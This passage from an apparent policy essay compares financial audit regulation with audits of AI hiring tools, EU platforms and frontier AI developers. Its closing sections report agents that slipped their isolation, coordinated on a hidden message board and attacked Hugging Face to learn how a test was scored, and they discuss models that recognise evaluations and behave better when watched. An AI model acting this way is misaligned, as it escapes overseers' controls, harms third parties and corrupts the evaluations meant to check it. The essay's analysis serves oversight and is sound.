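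Enforcement has weakened as well. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board took 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule, adopted two years earlier, that would have required the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Its reasons were much the same as those that led legislators to reconsider outside audits for AI developers.

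The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find the clients and accounts that deserve the most attention. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), he says this could let the PCAOB inspect more audits. It would also give firms some influence over what inspectors examine. According to the PCAOB (2026), an advisory council was still discussing the changes in August.

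The speed with which this happened matters for proposals to create a PCAOB for AI. The independence from the civil service that reformers admire did not protect the board, because the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. An AI body with the same design would have the same weakness, and its deficiency rates would be even harder to interpret because there would be no long series of earlier results for comparison.

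### Wirecard

In June 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in trustee accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later. EY had approved its accounts for about ten years.

Checking that a client's cash exists is one of the most basic jobs in an audit, and auditors usually do it by asking the bank directly. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY failed to ask a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to keep large sums, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and its trustee. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients.

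The Financial Times had been publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts since 2015, with help from whistleblowers inside the company. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against the journalists. Wirecard eventually hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to examine the allegations. After about six months, KPMG reported that it could not verify a large part of the company's profits. EY had audited Wirecard every year for a decade, but nobody had asked it to investigate such specific allegations.

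In a 2024 survey of some 1,900 fraud cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, external auditors uncovered about 3 percent of the frauds, while tips uncovered 43 percent. The survey understates what audits achieve because it can't count the frauds they deterred. Still, given how many frauds tips uncovered, it is concerning that California's legislators cut back SB 53's whistleblower protection in the same round of amendments that removed its audit requirement.

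### Reasonable assurance and the expectation gap

When auditors approve a company's accounts, they give "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence, but not a guarantee. Auditors test samples, and they largely ignore errors too small to affect an investor's decision. A common rule of thumb sets that limit at about 5 percent of profit before tax. In a company with a pre-tax profit of €100 million, an employee could steal €3 million without necessarily making the auditor's opinion wrong.

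Much of the public expects more from an audit than it provides, such as assurance that the company is honest or will survive the year. Accountants call this difference the expectation gap. Brenda Porter's *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), which used surveys in New Zealand, attributed 34 percent of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50 percent to reasonable expectations that auditing standards did not yet require auditors to meet, and 16 percent to a perception that auditors were failing to do what the standards already required.

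Auditors sometimes blame the expectation gap for criticism that they have earned. It was reasonable for the public to expect EY to find out whether Wirecard's €1.9 billion existed. Inspection results can be misread in a similar way. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry body, correctly warns that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm, but it also cites falling deficiency rates as progress.

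The gap would probably be wider for AI. Many newspaper readers would take a good report under SB 315 to mean that the model is safe, not just that the company followed its own framework. Financial auditors at least have standard wording for their opinions, which experienced readers have learned to interpret. Brundage and colleagues proposed assurance levels to give AI auditors something comparable.

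### What carries over to AI

In Ge and colleagues' study, the exempt companies' largest real loss came from weaknesses that no outsider reported and that managers then left unfixed. This is the most useful finding for AI, because a developer that has stopped logging who can copy its model's weights could easily leave that problem unfixed too. The cost evidence also applies to AI, and it supports exempting small developers but not the largest.

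But finance has three advantages that AI lacks. One is that its rules are settled. Accountants argue about how to value a doubtful loan, but they share detailed standards for what counts as revenue or debt and how much evidence an auditor needs. A PCAOB inspector who finds an audit deficient can therefore cite the paragraph of the standard it failed to meet. An inspector of AI audits who disagreed with the auditor would often have only their own opinion to cite.

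Financial auditors can also measure every mistake in a set of accounts in dollars, so they can add the mistakes up and compare the total with a limit. An AI auditor might find that 3 percent of dangerous requests get past a filter, and that two employees had access to the model's weights without any record of it. These findings have no common unit, so the auditor could not do the same with them. Researchers would also have trouble. Ge and colleagues could weigh fees against losses because both were in dollars, but a similar study of AI audits would have to put a dollar value on a catastrophe that did not happen.

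People with their own money at stake also read company accounts. Investors react to an earnings report within minutes, and lenders noticed which British companies had dropped their audits. A few AI developers have shareholders who might read an audit report closely, but they would be looking for risks to the share price. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, even if the harm to everyone else is many times larger.

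This last difference makes the benefits of AI audits harder to measure but strengthens the case for making them compulsory. Most of the losses that Ge and colleagues counted fell on the exempt companies' own shareholders, who could have demanded a voluntary attestation. People outside an AI company who would be harmed by its mistakes have no vote on whether it hires an auditor.

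## What audits of AI systems and online platforms have found so far

Opponents of audit mandates say that nobody can yet audit AI well enough to justify a mandate. Supporters reply that auditors will learn only by doing audits. Enough audits have now been done to test both views. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first compulsory audits in late 2024. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators continuing access to their companies.

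Auditors have been most useful on questions with clear answers, such as whether a platform promptly tells people its decisions on their complaints. They have mostly avoided saying whether a system or platform is safe, or have answered only by checking the paperwork.

### New York City's bias audit

Local Law 144 covers employers in New York City that use software to make, or substantially assist, decisions about hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists their three main duties: to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the software.

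The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose the software has screened 1,500 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White men** | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| **White women** | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.90 |
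| **Black men** | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.90 |
| **Black women** | 300 | 105 | 35% | 0.70 |

Women have a ratio of 0.85 to men, and Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84 to white applicants, both above the usual warning level of 0.8. The ratio of 0.70 for Black women appears only because the law also requires ratios for groups that combine sex and race.

The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. If ten Native Americans had also applied and three had passed, their ratio would have been 0.60, but one more pass would have raised it to 0.80. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, but it means the smallest minorities often get no result.

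When software gives each applicant a score instead of a pass or fail, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison is of little use for judging an employer that interviews only the top 5 percent, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5 percent.

A bias audit under Local Law 144 also does not measure whether the software picks good employees or whether it is biased by age. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case about bias in hiring software, which had automatically rejected older applicants.

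Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can post a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the software without breaking this law, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can exclude some past periods if it discloses the choice. Most employers rent the software from a vendor, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see how it works or what data the vendor trained it on.

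### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They found bias audits from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13 (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

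These numbers look like mass disobedience, but nobody can tell from them how many employers broke the law. Software counts under the city's rules only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on its output alone;
- gives its output more weight than any other factor;
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

The employer decides for itself whether it does any of these. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and an outsider can't tell which of them is covered. An employer that hasn't posted an audit may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that missing evidence of compliance doesn't show that an employer broke the law.

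They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City, though it still used it elsewhere. Another had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its software.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but these audits are probably not a fair sample. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the products on sale, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

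Employers have a fairly obvious reason to do this, because a bad ratio on their own website could help someone suing them for discrimination. Such a lawsuit can cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Under the law, employers decide for themselves whether they have to publish this possible evidence against them.

The study covered only employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer popular internships, and it took place when the law was new. Practice may differ in other kinds of work. But a larger sample would have had the same problem, because the city keeps no list of covered employers and no central collection of audits.

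### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective".

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of these calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had received very few complaints, but with calls handled this way, the low number is almost no help in estimating how many employers comply.

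The department had also checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells bias audits, say these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

Those 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so they had at least tried to comply. The 17 problems are therefore evidence about the quality of existing audits, but not about employers that never commissioned one.

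Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But the Comptroller concluded that the department could look for violations without a complaint and rarely did. The department had also arranged to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation but hardly used it.

The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up ways of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those were probably the most important recommendations, since rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain.

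The agency now has less reason to cite a lack of resources. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Better enforcement could fix the misrouted calls and careless reviews, but employers would still decide for themselves whether the law covers them unless the city changes that rule.

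Other states have not copied New York City's audit requirement. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut's SB 5, which borrows from the New York law, will require employers to tell applicants about the software they use from October 2027, but not to audit it. Evidence that an employer tested for bias may still count if someone sues. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, but it does not require employers to measure that effect. New York City requires the measurement but sets no limit on the result, so each law would work better if it added the other's requirement.

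### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of them must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers areas ranging from complaint handling to the risks the service creates for elections, children and public health.

The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The provision, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), also requires the auditor to recommend specific measures and a timetable unless the opinion is "positive". The European Commission, which enforces these duties, receives the report, and the platform publishes it with an account of what it has done in response.

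Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. For the other two, X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* points out that many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms.

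The auditors did report failures. Every report in the first round except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, writes Gjorgjiev (2026). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the share of each kind of opinion on individual duties:

| Opinion on individual duties | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 72% | 79% |
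| **Positive with comments** | 17% | 15% |
| **Negative** | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look much harsher. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion, about the same share as in the first. A single negative finding normally makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform can meet almost all its duties and still fail. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that auditors always tell paying clients what they want to hear.

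The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX were also due for their first audits in the second round, but neither had published one by December 2025.

### Why negative findings fell by almost half

KPMG, one of the auditors, describes the change between the rounds as steady improvement. Platforms probably did improve, because they had a year to fix the defects auditors had listed, but three other things may also have contributed to the change.

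Four of the 23 services were audited for the first time, so the group of companies changed. More importantly, the percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no opinion. Suppose an auditor examines 100 duties and finds ten violations, a negative rate of 10 percent. If it instead gives no opinion on five of those ten, the rate falls to about 5 percent even though the platform has fixed nothing.

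Auditors also present their results differently. In one year, Wikipedia went from having no negative opinions to having the highest share of any service, with the same auditor. Part of this increase may come from how the opinions were reported and counted. The auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty within the article.

The Commission's cases allow a rough comparison between audits and enforcement. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. It had closed three of the investigations, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a fine. Auditors examined every duty of every service each year, which no regulator of that size could do, but they could not force platforms to make changes.

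### Definite duties and vague ones

The duty platforms most often failed in 2025 was to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43 percent of the audit reports. There is little room for argument about these findings, because an auditor can take a sample of complaints, check the dates and read the messages.

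Articles 34 and 35 are much vaguer. They require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public debate or to children's wellbeing, and nobody has settled what counts as enough. For *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented procedure and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. Only X received a negative opinion.

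His example is the duty to assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do such an assessment. None of the three named a particular feature that should have been assessed, because that would have required the auditor to decide how large an impact is critical. The objection that trade associations raised in America, that standards are missing, fits these audits fairly well.

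DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms checked a relatively simple duty, a rule on labelling influencers' advertisements. The auditors interpreted the rule differently and tested compliance with varying rigour, yet all eight platforms passed.

### The auditors' disclaimers

Auditors were least willing to reach conclusions where the Commission was already investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised its members that, in many such cases, they should give no conclusion on the duty under investigation. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok accordingly issued disclaimers on Articles 34 and 35.

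The auditors say they give no opinion on duties under Commission investigation because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later reaches a different conclusion. The stated reason is weak, because an auditor can always say what evidence it had. Financial auditors do not stop work when the tax authorities open an inquiry. During an investigation, which can last for years, the public gets no independent opinion on the duties that most worry the regulator.

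FTI Consulting did not follow the advice when it audited X. It concluded that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the risks from data separately but never provided the document. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving up some borderline posts while showing them to fewer people. X had counted this only as a safeguard, although leaving the posts up can also create a risk.

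X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying the Commission's investigation was still open and the law was unclear. X hired BDO for the next audit round, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. BDO's other conclusions were all positive or positive with comments.

X's change of auditors resembles the pattern the Gujarat researchers set out to prevent, in which a company can escape a critical auditor by choosing another. The law allowed the change, and nothing required X to explain it. This is only one case, though, and companies change auditors for many reasons.

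BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. EY faced a similar number at Facebook and Instagram but gave no overall opinion. This difference comes from the auditors and not from the platforms.

### Checking the documents or testing the system

The first audits followed ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard from accounting. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) list its methods: reading documents, watching a procedure, questioning staff, getting confirmation from outsiders, and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. They examined the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that the audits used inconsistent methods and had little technical depth.

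The methods suit a payment system, where an approval rule that works today will probably work tomorrow. But what a recommendation system shows depends on the behaviour of millions of users, so a policy document can accurately describe what engineers intended and still be wrong about what a 14-year-old sees.

Companies' own explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok, which tells users why it has recommended a video. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment. An auditor who relied on such explanations to judge TikTok's openness about its recommendations would have credited it for false statements.

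Their alternative is to simulate users. To test the ban on showing children advertisements based on profiling, an auditor could create accounts for a fictional 14-year-old and adult, have both watch the same football videos, and compare the advertisements each receives. If the child's account gets many more football advertisements than a child's account with no history, the platform is probably profiling the child.

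This would produce much better evidence about behaviour, but small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result. A few dozen accounts also cannot represent every country and language. The auditor would still have to read documents and interview staff to find out why the platform behaved as it did.

### The Carnegie Mellon trial

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University describe a prototype assessment that they have tried out. It grades both how an organisation builds an AI system and the results, and gives the system as a whole one of four grades. The lowest grade means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge, so a company that refuses access cannot get a neutral result.

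They tested it at two large organisations, on a private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first tool and seven about the second.

The interviews revealed problems that a test of the software would have missed. The company had built its tagging tool largely because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. One designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an employee who used the system wanted to know how its decisions affected people afterwards, but had no way to find out.

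By the time of the assessments, some staff had left both projects, and those who remained struggled to remember early decisions. An assessment before anyone built the tagging tool could have saved the company most of the expense.

The trial provides only early evidence that the method works. The researchers tested their own design, had no comparison group, and did not check whether either organisation improved afterwards. They also did not collect the systems' data or performance records, so they tested the half of the method that examines process much more than the half that examines results. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

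Six outside experts who reviewed the method mostly thought it was sound and easy to learn, though one found it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for a third-party review. The researchers agree that companies currently have little incentive to take part. This supports the case for a legal duty to take part more than the case for this method.

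### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Evaluators of frontier AI have usually had far less access than financial auditors. METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed what evaluators can learn with more access. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR published its findings in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

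METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently more to learn how OpenAI would score the test than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face could examine what had reached its own computers, but it could hardly have learned from that how many agents were in contact or what they were trying to achieve. Without an outside investigator, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. The investigation also established that the safeguard meant to isolate the agents had failed, which is more useful to know than whether the company had followed its policy.

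The counts are more certain than the motive, which investigators have to infer from what the agents wrote and did. METR was also investigating an attack that was already known, so its success does not show that an auditor visiting once a year would have found the message board beforehand.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Both leading developers have since arranged for outside evaluators to be in place before something goes wrong. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI announced its own in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

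| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded assessors** | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| **Right to publish** | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| **What the company can do** | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

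Under the new terms, developers give up much of the control over publication that they had when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January. The terms do less to reduce developers' control over scope, at least at OpenAI, where an assessor might examine one subject well but have no right to examine another. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

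Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. They may well learn as much as bank examiners do, but bank examiners work for the state and can legally demand documents, while METR is there by invitation. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, and an assessor who knows this may find it hard to refuse a request for a delay. METR is well known enough that either company would attract suspicion by ending its access, but a less famous evaluator would not have that protection.

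METR is also working inside both companies, so it can compare their practices, which an auditor working with only one company could not do. But if METR tends to miss certain problems, that could affect what the public learns about two of the most important developers.

These arrangements are too new to have a track record. But they weaken the claim that deep access is impractical, because two companies with very valuable secrets have agreed to terms for it. A law could build on those terms by making access compulsory and letting someone other than the company set its scope.

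### Results that go out of date

If a New York employer posts a bias audit in January and the vendor updates the software in March, the employer can leave the January figures on its website for another ten months, even though they describe the old version.

Platforms' recommendations respond to what users do, so they can change even without an update. The EU audits cover a one-year period, and platforms publish them months after it ends. If a parent reads in November that a platform protected children adequately, the service may have changed several times since the period audited.

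New York City could reduce the problem by requiring each posted audit to include the software version, as Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier audits. Even a crude rule, such as repeating the calculation whenever the vendor retrains the model, would be better than a fixed schedule.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on a system behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use. But for years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test. University researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

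With AI, nobody has to write such software. A model may notice the artificial style of a test question and respond more carefully. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in one, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face show that some models will go to great lengths to find out how a test works.

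A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly distort an audit. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1 percent of real cases, but recognises 80 percent of tests and gives no dangerous help in those. An auditor who ran 1,000 tests would expect to see about two failures instead of ten, and would report one-fifth of the real risk. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

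The Volkswagen researchers' solution also partly works for AI. An auditor can compare test results with records of how the model behaved for real users, and some of OpenAI's assessors, such as Goodfire, specialise in examining a model's internal workings for signs that don't appear in its answers. Both approaches need access that only the developer can give. Neither helps much with a new model before it has real users, when the developer most needs to know whether it is safe to release.
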